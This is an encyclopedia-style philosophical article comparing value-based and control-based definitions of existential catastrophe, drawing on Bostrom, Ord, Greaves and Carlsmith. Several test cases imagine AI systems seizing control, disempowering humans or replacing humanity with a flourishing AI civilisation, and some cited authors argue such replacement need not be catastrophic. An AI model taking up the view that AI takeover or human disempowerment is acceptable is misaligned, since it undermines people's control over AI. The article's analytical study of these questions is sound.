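# Existential catastrophe defined by lost value or by who ends up in control

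## The two questions a definition can ask about an outcome

An existential catastrophe, in the standard usage, is human extinction or some comparably bad and lasting loss for humanity's future. An existential risk is the chance of such an event. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept, and people who study nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) now use it for dangers from which humanity would not recover. Most of them follow Bostrom and another philosopher, Toby Ord, who define existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's "potential", roughly the worth of the futures still open to it. This definition is value-based, because whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how much future value it removes.

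Under an agent-based definition, whether an event is an existential catastrophe depends on which agents hold control afterwards. For example, humans losing control of the future to AI systems would be enough on its own. Few authors state such a definition in pure form. Many write about loss of control as the thing to fear, but it is often unclear whether they mean that the loss would be the catastrophe or that it would very probably lead to one.

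How much value is lost and who ends up in control are separate questions. In one imagined case, AI systems take control of the world from people by force, and the last humans die a generation later. The AIs then build a civilisation that spreads over many star systems and lasts a billion years. Its members are conscious, have friendships and projects, and live very good lives. The takeover may have destroyed hardly any of the future's value, but it left AIs permanently in control. This outcome may therefore not count as an existential catastrophe if the term is defined by lost value, but it is a total one if the term is defined by human control.

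Serious writers accept the value-based answer. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of the possible definitions, Greaves (2023) holds that AI could replace *Homo sapiens* as the dominant kind of being on Earth without catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the AIs had the intelligence and sentience that make humans special. Greaves adds in a footnote that even if AIs that feel nothing took over and humanity died out, this need not be an existential catastrophe, as long as the AIs went on to create many other beings whose lives went well.

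Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) also illustrates the difference between the two questions. Its argument for worrying about AI ends with a separate premise that the permanent and unintentional disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith needs this premise because his definition, loosely Ord's, concerns the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take. If the definition were about control, the premise would be close to true by definition.

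### The basic terms

Extinction and existential catastrophe overlap but are not the same. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, describe a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth, uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, and lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. The eruption causes the extinction, but most of the damage came earlier, when the regime became impossible to escape, and they want a term that applies to that moment. Greaves adds other disasters that humanity survives, such as a nuclear war that leaves a small population at subsistence level, never to rebuild an advanced civilisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as distinct kinds of existential catastrophe.

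Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the worry is about early extinction. And if humans slowly evolved into another species, *Homo sapiens* would be gone, but there would be nothing to regret. Greaves therefore settles on the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. Under that wording, the AI civilisation case above does not count as an extinction, although humans are extinct in the everyday sense.

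Cotton-Barratt and Ord deliberately define "value" broadly, as whatever we care about and want in the world. On most views that includes the welfare of every moral patient, meaning any being whose welfare or interests matter for their own sake. Moral patients include people, animals and possibly AIs.

Since nobody knows how the future will go, writers often work with expected value: the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that will very likely last until humanity dies out but has about a 1% chance of falling. Put some invented numbers on it, with zero standing for immediate and painless extinction. Let a free future be worth 100 and a future under the dictatorship be worth 5. After the takeover, the expected value of the future is

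0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5 = 1 + 4.95 = 5.95.

A free future is still possible, but the expected value is about 94% lower than in a world where one was certain. Whether that drop counts as a catastrophe depends on the threshold, which is the share of value (or of control) that must be lost. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

Control is harder to define. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people who write about losing control seldom explain what it is. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, reliably achieve them, and change them later. For existential catastrophe, the relevant kind is long-run control, which is the ability to steer what happens, including by reversing earlier decisions.

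They observe that control exists at different levels, so a person might choose a job, a city and a spouse while having no say in what the economy produces or who commands the police. It also depends on whose control is meant, since one group can hold control that another has lost. They add that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone can be enough.

Disempowerment means that nearly all humans lose meaningful control over resources and outcomes, whether or not they survive. This definition leaves open how well things go afterwards. The same is true of the wording that *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) quotes from the International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Most readers will infer, perhaps rightly, that the outcome would be terrible, but that isn't part of the wording.

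Lock-in happens when values, institutions or a distribution of power become effectively permanent. People can live under lock-in without knowing it. In one of Greaves's examples, AI technology makes a dictatorship impossible to overthrow, but only the regime's inner core knows this. Everyone else organises resistance and rationally hopes it will succeed, perhaps for the rest of history. Greaves is inclined to say that the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over, and that if people later discovered the truth, they would only be finding evidence of it.

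A successor is a being or civilisation, biological or artificial, that replaces humanity as the main influence on the future. The forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes a passage in which Ord asks readers to count any new moral agents that humans give rise to as part of "humanity". So an author who writes that "humanity" must keep its potential may mean AIs as well as people.

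### Four kinds of outcome

Crossing the question about value with the question about control gives a grid of four cells.

| | Most of the future's value survives | Most of the future's value disappears |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep control** | No catastrophe on either definition | Catastrophe on a value-based definition only |
| **Humans lose control** | Catastrophe on an agent-based definition only | Catastrophe on both definitions |

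The definitions disagree about only two kinds of outcome: those where humans keep control but the future is poor, and those where humans lose control but the future goes well. Both are possible in principle. Greaves's flourishing successors are an example of a good future without human control. On bad futures under human control, *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* argues that people vary enormously in how moral they are, and that the kind of person who would seize absolute power is probably at the bad end of the range.

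Globaia's *How It Could Go*, an online chart, similarly places 34 imagined AI futures by how much control humans retain and how well humans fare. But human wellbeing is narrower than value. A civilisation of happy AIs with no people in it would have no human wellbeing, yet it might still contain a great deal of value. The Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence survey*, a companion to the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, comes closer to the grid's two questions, with one item on who should be in control and another on what a future civilisation should strive for.

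The grid simplifies, because control and value both come in degrees. A small change in a threshold can move an outcome near it into a different cell. The word "humans" is also ambiguous. If one family rules the planet forever, some humans have control but nearly all have none, and an agent-based definition has to specify whether that counts as human control.

The two questions overlap for someone who values human self-government for its own sake, not only for what it produces. For that person, losing control is already a loss of value, so there are fewer outcomes in which humans lose control but value is preserved. If self-government is nearly all the person cares about, there are none, and the dispute over definitions mostly disappears, at least for cases of lost control.

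### Seven test cases

Seven imagined outcomes are enough to show where the definitions agree and disagree. Several resemble futures described in Tegmark's book, and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises all twelve of those futures. Each outcome assumes certain facts, including some that would be hard to check in real life, such as whether an AI is conscious.

In *extinction with no successor*, all humans die long before physics would make survival impossible, and no being of comparable intelligence and sentience ever takes their place, so no one controls the future. The cause could be a war, a pathogen or an AI system that breaks down soon afterwards.

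In *indifferent AI takeover*, AI systems seize control to pursue goals unrelated to anyone's welfare. Humanity is not extinct, because the AI systems preserve a few humans, perhaps some thousands in a reserve, but they use everything else within reach for purposes worth almost nothing. This is close to Tegmark's "Zookeeper" scenario, in which an all-powerful AI keeps some people around and they lament their fate.

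*Comfortable disempowerment* is gentler. People are safe, healthy and rich, and they run their private lives as they like. AI systems run the economy, the government and the armed forces, and humans can no longer change the general direction or take power back. This may have happened without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how AI could gradually replace human labour and thought until voting and consumer choice have little influence. In Tegmark's version, the AI hides so well that many people doubt it exists. The description of comfortable disempowerment deliberately leaves open what the AIs do with the rest of the universe.

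In *permanent human dictatorship*, a small group of people, rather than an AI, takes over the world and uses obedient AI systems to watch everyone and crush resistance. Nobody can ever remove the rulers or their chosen heirs, and life for most people is permanently grim.

In *poor values fixed by free choice*, people debate openly and widely agree to adopt values or institutions that leave the future far worse than it could have been, then make them irreversible. They might permanently ban settlement beyond Earth, or build an economy on digital minds whose suffering they wrongly believe isn't real. Most of the people who made the choice are content with it. No other agent has taken control from them, but later generations cannot undo what they did.

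The last two cases end with identical civilisations, both matching the one described at the start, which is huge, long-lived and full of good lives. In *forced replacement by flourishing AIs*, AI systems kill or displace humanity against its will and then build this civilisation. In *chosen handover to flourishing AIs*, people who understand what they are doing, and who could refuse, decide to pass control to AI successors and let humanity come to a peaceful end. Tegmark's "Descendants" scenario is similar to the chosen handover. In it, AIs give humans a graceful exit, and humans see the AIs as worthy children. Any difference between the two cases must come from how the AIs got control and what happened to the people who had it before.

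### Why the choice matters

Two people can quote the same probability of "existential catastrophe" and mean different events. The figure of 10% appeared in several places in 2026. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models a question from a survey of AI researchers, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Globaia points out that the survey sets no date. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gave a chance of more than 10% for human extinction within a decade. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" for P(doom), the informal name for the probability that AI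 ends in disaster. If people lost power to AI but lived comfortably, the event in Kauk's question would arguably have happened, but the extinction Hubinger described would not.

The same thing can happen with a single forecaster. In 2023 the AI researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* divides the 46% into 22% for takeover, 9% for extinction by other routes, and 15% for failures such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the 46% beside Holden Karnofsky's 50% and Yoshua Bengio's 20%, with a warning that people define "doom" differently. The list doesn't include the 22%, so a reader can't tell from it how likely Christiano thought it was that AIs would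 end up in charge.

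## Defining catastrophe by lost potential

The definition of existential catastrophe as lost potential has had three main wordings. The earliest is in Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts dangers by how many people they threaten and how badly each person would suffer. For example, a car theft is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal, where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

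"Terminal" covers more than death. Bostrom counts a life sentence and permanent severe brain damage as terminal for one person because either can end any prospect of the life that person hoped for. An existential catastrophe does the same to humanity. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrific but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover.

In 2013 Bostrom reworded his definition to cover, as Greaves quotes it, "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "premature" excludes the extinction of a civilisation that flourishes until it has used up everything within reach. Bostrom had said in 2002 that such an ending shouldn't count, but the old wording didn't make this clear.

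Adding "desirable" mattered more, because humanity also has the potential for war and cruelty on an unprecedented scale, and losing that potential would be good. But the word also means that applying the second half of the definition requires some view about what is desirable.

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) shortened the definition to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord defines the catastrophe first and then defines the risk as whatever threatens to cause it, whereas Bostrom had defined only the risk. Ord doesn't mention extinction separately because, as Greaves explains, humanity's potential is gone if humanity dies out. Ord also omits the word "permanent", although he still means that the loss must be permanent, and replaces "Earth-originating intelligent life" with "humanity", a change that Greaves considers superficial.

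Ord leaves vague how much potential must be lost for a catastrophe to count as existential, but says that very little can remain. Michael Aird, in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, worries that readers will take "destruction" to mean complete destruction, and would rather write "the vast majority" of humanity's potential. Under that wording, a smaller permanent loss would need another name, even if it was important.

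### Bostrom's four classes

Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into four classes. In 2002 he called them bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. His plainer names from 2013 are extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination.

Extinction is the fairly sudden end of Earth-originating intelligent life, by accident or on purpose. Bostrom's examples include nuclear war, an engineered virus, and a superintelligence that turns the whole solar system into a calculating device to solve a mathematical problem someone gave it.

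In permanent stagnation, human life goes on but never develops into "posthumanity", Bostrom's word for a society of beings with technologically enhanced minds and bodies and much longer lives. Survivors of a collapse might fail to rebuild because the earlier civilisation had burned the easily reached coal and oil. A world government might halt progress for good. Or the technology might be too difficult. Bostrom counts even this last case as an existential catastrophe, though nobody has done anything wrong and nothing dramatic has happened.

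Flawed realisation means that posthumanity arrives but achieves only a small part of what was possible and desirable. For example, the first person to have their mind transferred to a computer might use that advantage to become superhumanly intelligent, stop anyone else from following, and arrange the world to suit their selfish tastes. An intolerant world government with mistaken religious or ethical convictions could do similar damage.

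In subsequent ruination, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually loses what made it worth having. Bostrom's main example is evolutionary competition among digital minds. They can copy themselves almost instantly, so competition could be fierce, and minds that use resources for play or other "hobbies" would lose ground to minds, possibly not even conscious, that use everything for growth.

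Only extinction can be recognised without first deciding what is desirable. An observer could also check whether posthumanity ever arrived, but stagnation is a catastrophe only if posthumanity is worth having. Someone who finds the idea of enhanced humans repellent would be glad it never arrived. Even with extinction, Bostrom admits to assuming that being alive is not worse than the alternative. If Silenus, in the Greek myth, was right that it is better not to exist, humanity's collective suicide would not be a disaster.

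Bostrom leaves one awkward case unresolved. If part of what makes a posthuman future desirable is that people alive today get to take part in it, then a smooth transition eighty years from now would be an existential catastrophe, because nearly all of those people would be dead. The same transition would be a great success if it didn't matter who took part.

Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. That figure covers all four classes of disaster, not just extinction, although he thought stagnation much less likely than extinction.

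### Why define catastrophe this way

The definition's main attraction is that it covers disasters that people survive. Ord describes losing our potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures, which could be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) adds a case in which an indifferent AI takes over but conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people have conserved giant pandas. It would be strange to count this as an existential catastrophe only once the last few humans died.

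The definition also covers losses that cause no immediate suffering. Convergence Analysis quotes Ord's comparison with parents who choose not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer that day, but the choice may have fixed a terrible outcome decades later. Similarly, if the future could be far better than the present, permanently giving up technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, even if life carried on as it is now. Ord dates a slow catastrophe, such as one from climate change, to the point of no return rather than to when people later feel the damage.

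Defenders also like that the definition leaves open what is valuable. Someone who thinks only welfare matters can use it, and so can someone who also cares about justice, knowledge or wild nature. Someone who doesn't know which view is right can still worry that humanity will lose the chance to find out and act on the answer.

Because the definition is so open, two people can accept the same wording and still disagree about nearly every case except extinction. A reader of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's paper similarly complained that their proposal to define catastrophe by lost expected value depends entirely on the word "value", whose meaning is unclear.

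There is also a problem with considering only drastic losses. In 2002 Bostrom offered a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential disaster. *Beyond Existential Risk* tests the rule on a choice about world government. Without one, there is a 1% chance that bioterrorists will kill everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. Let a free future be worth 100 and extinction 0, and ignore all other risks. Refusing the world government then has an expected value of

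0.99 × 100 = 99,

while accepting it gives 95. Maxipok nevertheless favours the world government, because a 5% loss is too small to be an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom's partial answer is that the concept of existential risk is most useful when the likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. In that case, small losses hardly matter. *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes that the likely futures divide this way, partly because a permanent world dictator could choose almost any kind of society, from the best possible to the worst. If the paper is right, people who want the future to go well shouldn't aim only at preventing existential catastrophes, but that doesn't make the definition wrong.

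### Three readings of "potential"

None of the three wordings specifies how to measure potential. Ord mentions two options in a footnote and leaves the choice to future work. Greaves examines those two and a third, and tests the idea on the dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling. (Greaves notes that Cotton-Barratt and Ord discussed a similar example in 2015.) The slight chance of escape is good, but Greaves doesn't think it stops the takeover from being an existential catastrophe. A satisfactory reading of "potential" should therefore imply that most of it is lost in the takeover.

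On the simplest reading, potential is the value of the best future still possible. It can fall but never rise, because a future that has become impossible can't become possible again. Greaves gives the example of skipping a party where you would have met your soulmate. The life you might have had together may now be impossible, and if it was the best life available to you, your potential has dropped.

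This reading wrongly implies that the dictatorship is not an existential catastrophe. On the earlier numbers (100 for a free future, 5 for one under the regime), the best possible future is still worth 100 after the takeover, because the regime might fall, so humanity has lost no potential.

Greaves's deeper objection is that perhaps nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. You might still meet the soulmate some other way. Even after extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity. If nothing becomes impossible, no event could reduce humanity's potential. One natural reply is that only realistic possibilities should count, but "realistic" presumably means "not too improbable". If probabilities matter, it is hard to see why we should consider only whether they exceed some cut-off.

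So Greaves prefers to read potential as expected value. With the same invented numbers, the takeover reduces expected value from 100 to 5.95, which is plainly a catastrophe. On this reading, defining catastrophe by lost potential is equivalent to defining it by lost expected value. Greaves accepts this and concludes that the word "potential" is fine as long as people understand it this way.

The remaining reading of "potential" is the expected value of the future *if humanity follows the best possible course of action*. This has some appeal, since a talented student who will probably waste her talent still has potential, and people often talk about humanity the same way. Greaves rejects this reading on the grounds that many of the scenarios that worry people are catastrophes precisely because nobody expects humanity to act well in them. The best possible course for the people in the dictatorship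 includes the rulers giving up power. If they did, the future would be worth 100 again, so on this reading too the takeover destroys no potential.

A defender could reply that the rulers shouldn't count as part of the "humanity" that acts well. Suppose that everyone else resists as skilfully as possible and so raises the chance of overthrow from 1% to 3%. Potential is then

0.03 × 100 + 0.97 × 5 = 3 + 4.85 = 7.85,

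and the takeover has destroyed about 92% of it. That is the verdict Greaves wants, but it depends entirely on whose choices the definition takes as fixed. The rulers are human, so leaving them out of "humanity" needs a justification that the definition doesn't supply.

If the unlikely escape happens and the regime falls after two centuries, Bostrom's word "permanent" seems to imply that the takeover was never an existential catastrophe. Ord, however, allows for existential catastrophes that leave a remote chance of recovery. Greaves suggests saying that an existential catastrophe took place and that an "existential eucatastrophe" later followed it, using Cotton-Barratt and Ord's term for an event about as good as an existential catastrophe is bad.

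### Whose potential?

Potential has to belong to someone, so even these value-based definitions refer to an agent. Ord chooses humanity because humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and argument. If humanity fails, he argues, the world loses the one force that can work out what is best and try to bring it about. He does not think that only humans matter, and he includes the value of other animals, the environment and any successors to *Homo sapiens*.

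That reason doesn't depend on human biology, so Ord extends "humanity" to any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. Bostrom writes "Earth-originating intelligent life" for a similar reason. Like Greaves, he thinks our descendants could stop belonging to our species without any catastrophe. But his phrase requires intelligence and an origin on Earth, while Ord's definition requires an ability to respond to moral reasons.

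The difference shows up with a hostile AI that kills everyone and keeps running. It is intelligent and comes from Earth, so if it also counts as "life", Earth-originating intelligent life hasn't gone extinct. Bostrom evidently didn't intend this reading, since he lists a superintelligence that annihilates humankind as an example of extinction. He classes a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and pursues faulty goals as flawed realisation. In a footnote, he says that one that holds humanity back indefinitely would also be a flawed realisation, unless it were too limited to count as some form of posthumanity itself. So a capable enough AI could apparently be a very bad kind of posthumanity.

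Whether an AI counts as life rarely affects what qualifies as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. If the AI goes on to create nothing of value, the potential for desirable development is lost either way. If it builds a flourishing civilisation, as in the case of forced replacement, and AIs count as life, neither half of the definition applies, so killing eight billion people would be an atrocity but not an existential catastrophe.

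Ord's wording gives a less stable answer, because it depends on whether the AI can respond to moral reasons. An AI that can't isn't part of "humanity", so if it kills all humans, humanity is extinct and its potential is gone. But if the AI understands moral arguments and could act on them, as many human tyrants could, but doesn't care to, it may be a new moral agent that humans gave rise to. "Humanity" would then survive as the AI that killed all humans, a result I doubt anyone wants.

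 Ord surely didn't mean it that way.

Aird's solution is to speak of the potential of humanity "or its descendants", and to say that replacement by a descendant isn't extinction if we would be happy for it to replace us. Digital copies of human minds might pass this test, and a hostile AI would fail it. But the test depends on whether we would approve of the successor rather than on where it came from, so a value judgement helps decide who belongs to "humanity".

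Aird rejects defining existential catastrophe as the loss of potential for value anywhere in the universe, regardless of who would create it. Intelligent aliens might exist, or another intelligent species might evolve on Earth after we are gone, and either might create a great deal of value. On this definition, human extinction would be an existential catastrophe only if such beings were unlikely or would do little good. Greaves agrees that our extinction should count even if an alien civilisation is thriving elsewhere.

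Specifying whose potential is lost also has an odd consequence, which Aird accepts. An existential catastrophe might in theory not be very bad, because someone else could make good use of the resources humanity would have used. It could also be worse than it looks, if they used those resources to do harm.

Ord's definition comes closer to an agent-based one when he describes our potential as what humanity can achieve through the combined actions of every human. Taken literally, this means that people who can no longer steer events have lost their potential even if AI systems give them a magnificent future, unless those AIs count as part of humanity. But Ord also says that the value of our actions depends on their effects on both humans and non-humans, so he probably doesn't mean that human control is essential.

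In a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith raises a related worry. If a future can be "open" however improbable it is, then excellent futures remain open to a totalitarian regime or a power-seeking AI, because it could choose them. Carlsmith compares this to his being able to jump out of a window, though he won't. A definition that counts such futures as remaining potential would miss some of the disasters people most fear. Including probability in the definition avoids this problem but requires an estimate of how good the future looked beforehand. Carlsmith, like Ord, does not settle whether to include it.

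## Defining catastrophe by lost expected value

In 2015 Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed a definition based on expected value, under which any event that destroys a large share of it is an existential catastrophe. They had in mind a dictatorship with a slight chance of escape, a case that Bostrom's definition doesn't clearly classify because it uses the word "permanent".

Their explanation is that potential comes in degrees. Expected value can drop a long way without reaching zero, so on their definition the takeover is a catastrophe as soon as it happens, even if the regime later falls. If the last hope of escape disappears instead, they count a second existential catastrophe, because humanity then loses most of the expected value it had left.

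The second verdict depends on how bad the regime is. With the numbers used earlier (100 for a free future, 5 for one under the regime, a 1% chance of escape), expected value after the takeover is 5.95. Losing the chance of escape lowers it to 5, a loss of 16%. If a future under the regime were worth 0.1, expected value would fall from about 1.1 to 0.1, a loss of 91%. So losing the chance of escape is a second catastrophe only if the regime is so bad that this 1% chance makes up most of humanity's remaining expected value.

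Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the choice of definition doesn't often matter, because the candidate definitions usually cover the same cases. They advise saying "extinction risk" whenever that term will do, since it needs no explanation.

### Existential eucatastrophes

Expected value can also rise, so the definition has a natural opposite. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "existential eucatastrophe" for an event that leaves much more expected value than there was before, and "existential hope" for the chance of one. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn near the end of a fairy tale. The origin of life, the rise of multicellular life and the rise of intelligence may have been existential eucatastrophes, to the extent that they weren't bound to happen. Greaves adds the industrial revolution and, among possible future cases, the settlement of space.

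Cotton-Barratt and Ord think Bostrom's definition implies that missing out on a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe, because the definition compares humanity with the most optimistic future it could reach. They find it more natural to talk about events than non-events. If life never starts on a planet where it might have, it is clearer to say that a eucatastrophe failed to happen than that a catastrophe went on for billions of years.

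Greaves has a simple model of how the two ideas are related. Take some development S, such as space settlement, and suppose (with invented numbers) that the future is worth 100 if S happens, 10 if it never does, and 0 if humanity goes extinct. If S has a 40% chance, expected value is

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = 46.

If S happens, expected value rises by 54, which more than doubles it. If something rules S out, expected value falls by 36, or 78%. Making S more likely therefore both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. But if S has a 95% chance, expected value is 95.5. S happening would then add only 4.5, which is too little to be a eucatastrophe, while ruling it out would reduce expected value by about 90%, which would be a catastrophe. If S has a 5% chance, S happening would be a eucatastrophe, but ruling it out would not be a catastrophe.

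### Value lost in fact or in expectation

Greaves develops her own version of the definition in stages. She first considers one without expectations, in which an existential catastrophe is any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She defines that value as what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. It includes effects on animals but not the pleasures of aliens we never meet, since those would continue without us.

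On this version, nobody living just after a takeover could be sure that it was an existential catastrophe, because the regime might be short-lived. Greaves doesn't see this as a fatal problem, since people could still judge that a certain kind of takeover would probably last, and preventing it would still reduce existential risk.

Under this definition, even a small kindness could be an existential catastrophe. Suppose you help someone across the road. This slightly changes who meets whom, and so who is later born, and a century later it leads to a permanent totalitarian takeover. Your help caused the loss of most of the future's value. Greaves finds it a little odd to call this a catastrophe, but perhaps harmless. Nobody could have foreseen the result, and refusing to help was just as likely to end in disaster.

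Most of what is bad about extinction or a permanent dictatorship lies in the ages that follow. Requiring the loss to be part of the event itself, as the deaths in the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami were part of the tsunami, would therefore exclude these central cases too. The definition could instead require the loss to be a reasonably predictable result of the event, but Greaves thinks it may then be more natural to use expected value.

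### Greaves's formula

In the expected-value version, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X]).

Here V is the value of each way the world could go, and p is the probability of each, given a particular evaluator's evidence at a particular time. E[V, p] is the expected value of the future before C. X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity. The probabilities p_C and p_X are what p becomes if we suppose that C or X happens, respectively. The threshold is α, which Greaves would set at 90% or perhaps 50%.

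The left side is the expected value lost if C happens, and the bracket on the right is the expected value lost if extinction happens. With α at 50%, C is an existential catastrophe if it loses more than half as much expected value as extinction would.

When losses are measured against the loss from extinction, it doesn't matter where zero falls on the scale. Suppose the future is worth 100, a takeover would reduce it to 30, and extinction would reduce it to 0. The takeover loses 70% as much value as extinction. Now suppose that wild animals would add 20 to the value of every outcome. The three figures become 120, 50 and 20, and the takeover still loses 70 compared with 100 for extinction. The formula also works for outcomes worse than extinction. A takeover that led to a future worth −50 on the original scale would lose 150% as much value as extinction.

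The benchmark works only if extinction would be extremely bad, as Greaves acknowledges. Some people doubt this, because they give far more weight to suffering than to happiness or because of what humans do to other animals. Imagine someone who puts the expected value of the future at −10 and extinction at 0. With α at 50%, the right side of the formula is

0.5 × (−10 − 0) = −5.

If someone thinks the future has negative expected value, the loss needed for an existential catastrophe can also be negative, say −5. An event that changes nothing costs 0, which is more than −5, so it would count as an existential catastrophe. Such a person may still want a term for permanent global tyranny, but needs another benchmark to define it. For people whose concern is animals, Greaves suggests counting only the value of human lives in themselves.

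### Bad news and bad events

The obvious way to "suppose" that C happens is to condition on it, which means updating your probabilities as if you had just learned that C happens. Greaves tests this method on *Secret lock-in*, her case of a dictatorship that only its inner core knows to be permanent, while a resistance movement still hopes to win. Let D be the event in which everyone else gets convincing evidence of the lock-in.

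To put invented numbers on it, suppose that before D people see a 10% chance that the regime is locked in. A locked-in future is worth 5, and a future in which the resistance has a real chance is worth 90. Expected value is then

0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 90 = 81.5.

Given D, the probability of lock-in rises to nearly 100% and expected value falls to about 5, a loss of 94%. D therefore counts as an existential catastrophe, although the regime was just as permanent the day before.

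D is bad news but does no harm. Decision theorists have a similar problem with acts that are evidence of a good outcome but don't help cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes two players who think exactly alike, know it, and have no contact. Cooperating is "auspicious but not efficacious" because one player's cooperation is good evidence that the other will cooperate but doesn't cause the other to.

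Greaves therefore prefers counterfactual imaging, a method that the philosopher David Lewis described. It measures what D would cause instead of what D would reveal. The method takes each possible world in which D doesn't happen and moves its probability to worlds with the same past that could have resulted if D had happened. This adds evidence of lock-in to each world without changing whether lock-in has occurred, so the evidence is misleading in worlds without lock-in. The probability of lock-in stays at 10%, expected value stays at 81.5, and D causes no loss. The original takeover still counts as a catastrophe, because it caused the terrible future.

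This result depends on how one describes D. Greaves introduces it as humanity's discovery that lock-in has occurred. Taken literally, this means every world containing D is locked in, because people can only discover a lock-in that has occurred. Imaging would then move all the probability to locked-in worlds, and D would again count as a catastrophe. The argument works if D is only the arrival of compelling evidence of lock-in, which is how Greaves describes it when she goes through the case.

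She thinks this makes little difference in practice. Even if D counted as a catastrophe, people would have no reason to spend money preventing it, since they probably couldn't make bad news about the regime less likely without making good news less likely too.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith illustrates the same problem with the example of discovering that the universe is much smaller than we thought. If our hopes depended on settling a large universe, this discovery could eliminate most of the future's expected value. Imaging also handles this case, because measuring the universe doesn't change its size.

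Imaging doesn't help with catastrophes that everyone already knows about. Greaves imagines a permanent dictatorship that began, publicly, in 2010. An evaluator in 2023 already knows about the takeover, so supposing that it happened doesn't lower expected value. One possible answer is that the takeover *was* an existential catastrophe relative to the evidence available before it happened. Greaves adds that Bayesian theories of science have the same difficulty explaining how facts that scientists already know can support a new theory. She thinks that problem must have an adequate answer, and that a similar one should work here.

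### Objective chances

Another way to keep bad news from counting as a catastrophe is to use probabilities that don't depend on anyone's evidence. Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities in mind, and Greaves works out a version of this idea. In her version, an existential catastrophe happens between two times if changes in the objective chances reduce expected value by a large enough fraction. In *Secret lock-in*, the chance of escape collapses when the regime becomes permanent, whether or not anyone outside it knows. The later discovery doesn't reduce the chance further.

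It is hard to say which chances these are. If the basic laws of physics are deterministic, whatever happens always had a chance of 1, so no event changes expected value. Greaves looks instead to the chances we use to describe the everyday world. A fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads even if physics fixes the result. President Kennedy could likewise put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". But biology, psychology and the social sciences describe the world at different levels, so we would have to choose a level or accept that whether an event counts as a catastrophe depends on it. Greaves finds this an unhelpful complication and leans towards basing the probabilities on evidence, though she thinks a reasonable person could disagree.

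### The same takeover from different baselines

With either kind of probability, whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how good the prospects were beforehand. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and the threshold for catastrophe is a 50% loss of expected value. A small group then takes permanent control of the world, and the future under its rule is worth 30.

If expected value was 100 before the takeover, the loss is

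(100 − 30) / (100 − 0) = 70%,

and the takeover is an existential catastrophe. Now suppose that there was a 50% chance of a war that would kill everyone, and that the new rulers will prevent it. Expected value beforehand was only 50, so the loss is

(50 − 30) / (50 − 0) = 40%,

and the takeover is not an existential catastrophe. The rulers are the same and so is the future they produce, but the verdicts are opposite. If the chance of war had been 90%, the baseline would have been 10 and the takeover would have tripled it. On Greaves's definition of the term, the dictatorship would then be an existential eucatastrophe.

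A defender can accept all of this. The takeover does destroy less expected value in a world that was probably going to die anyway, and people deciding how hard to resist it ought to know that. This seems right as advice about what to do, but it is an odd way to classify tyrannies, because people living under the regime a thousand years later would be no better off for learning that a war had once been likely.

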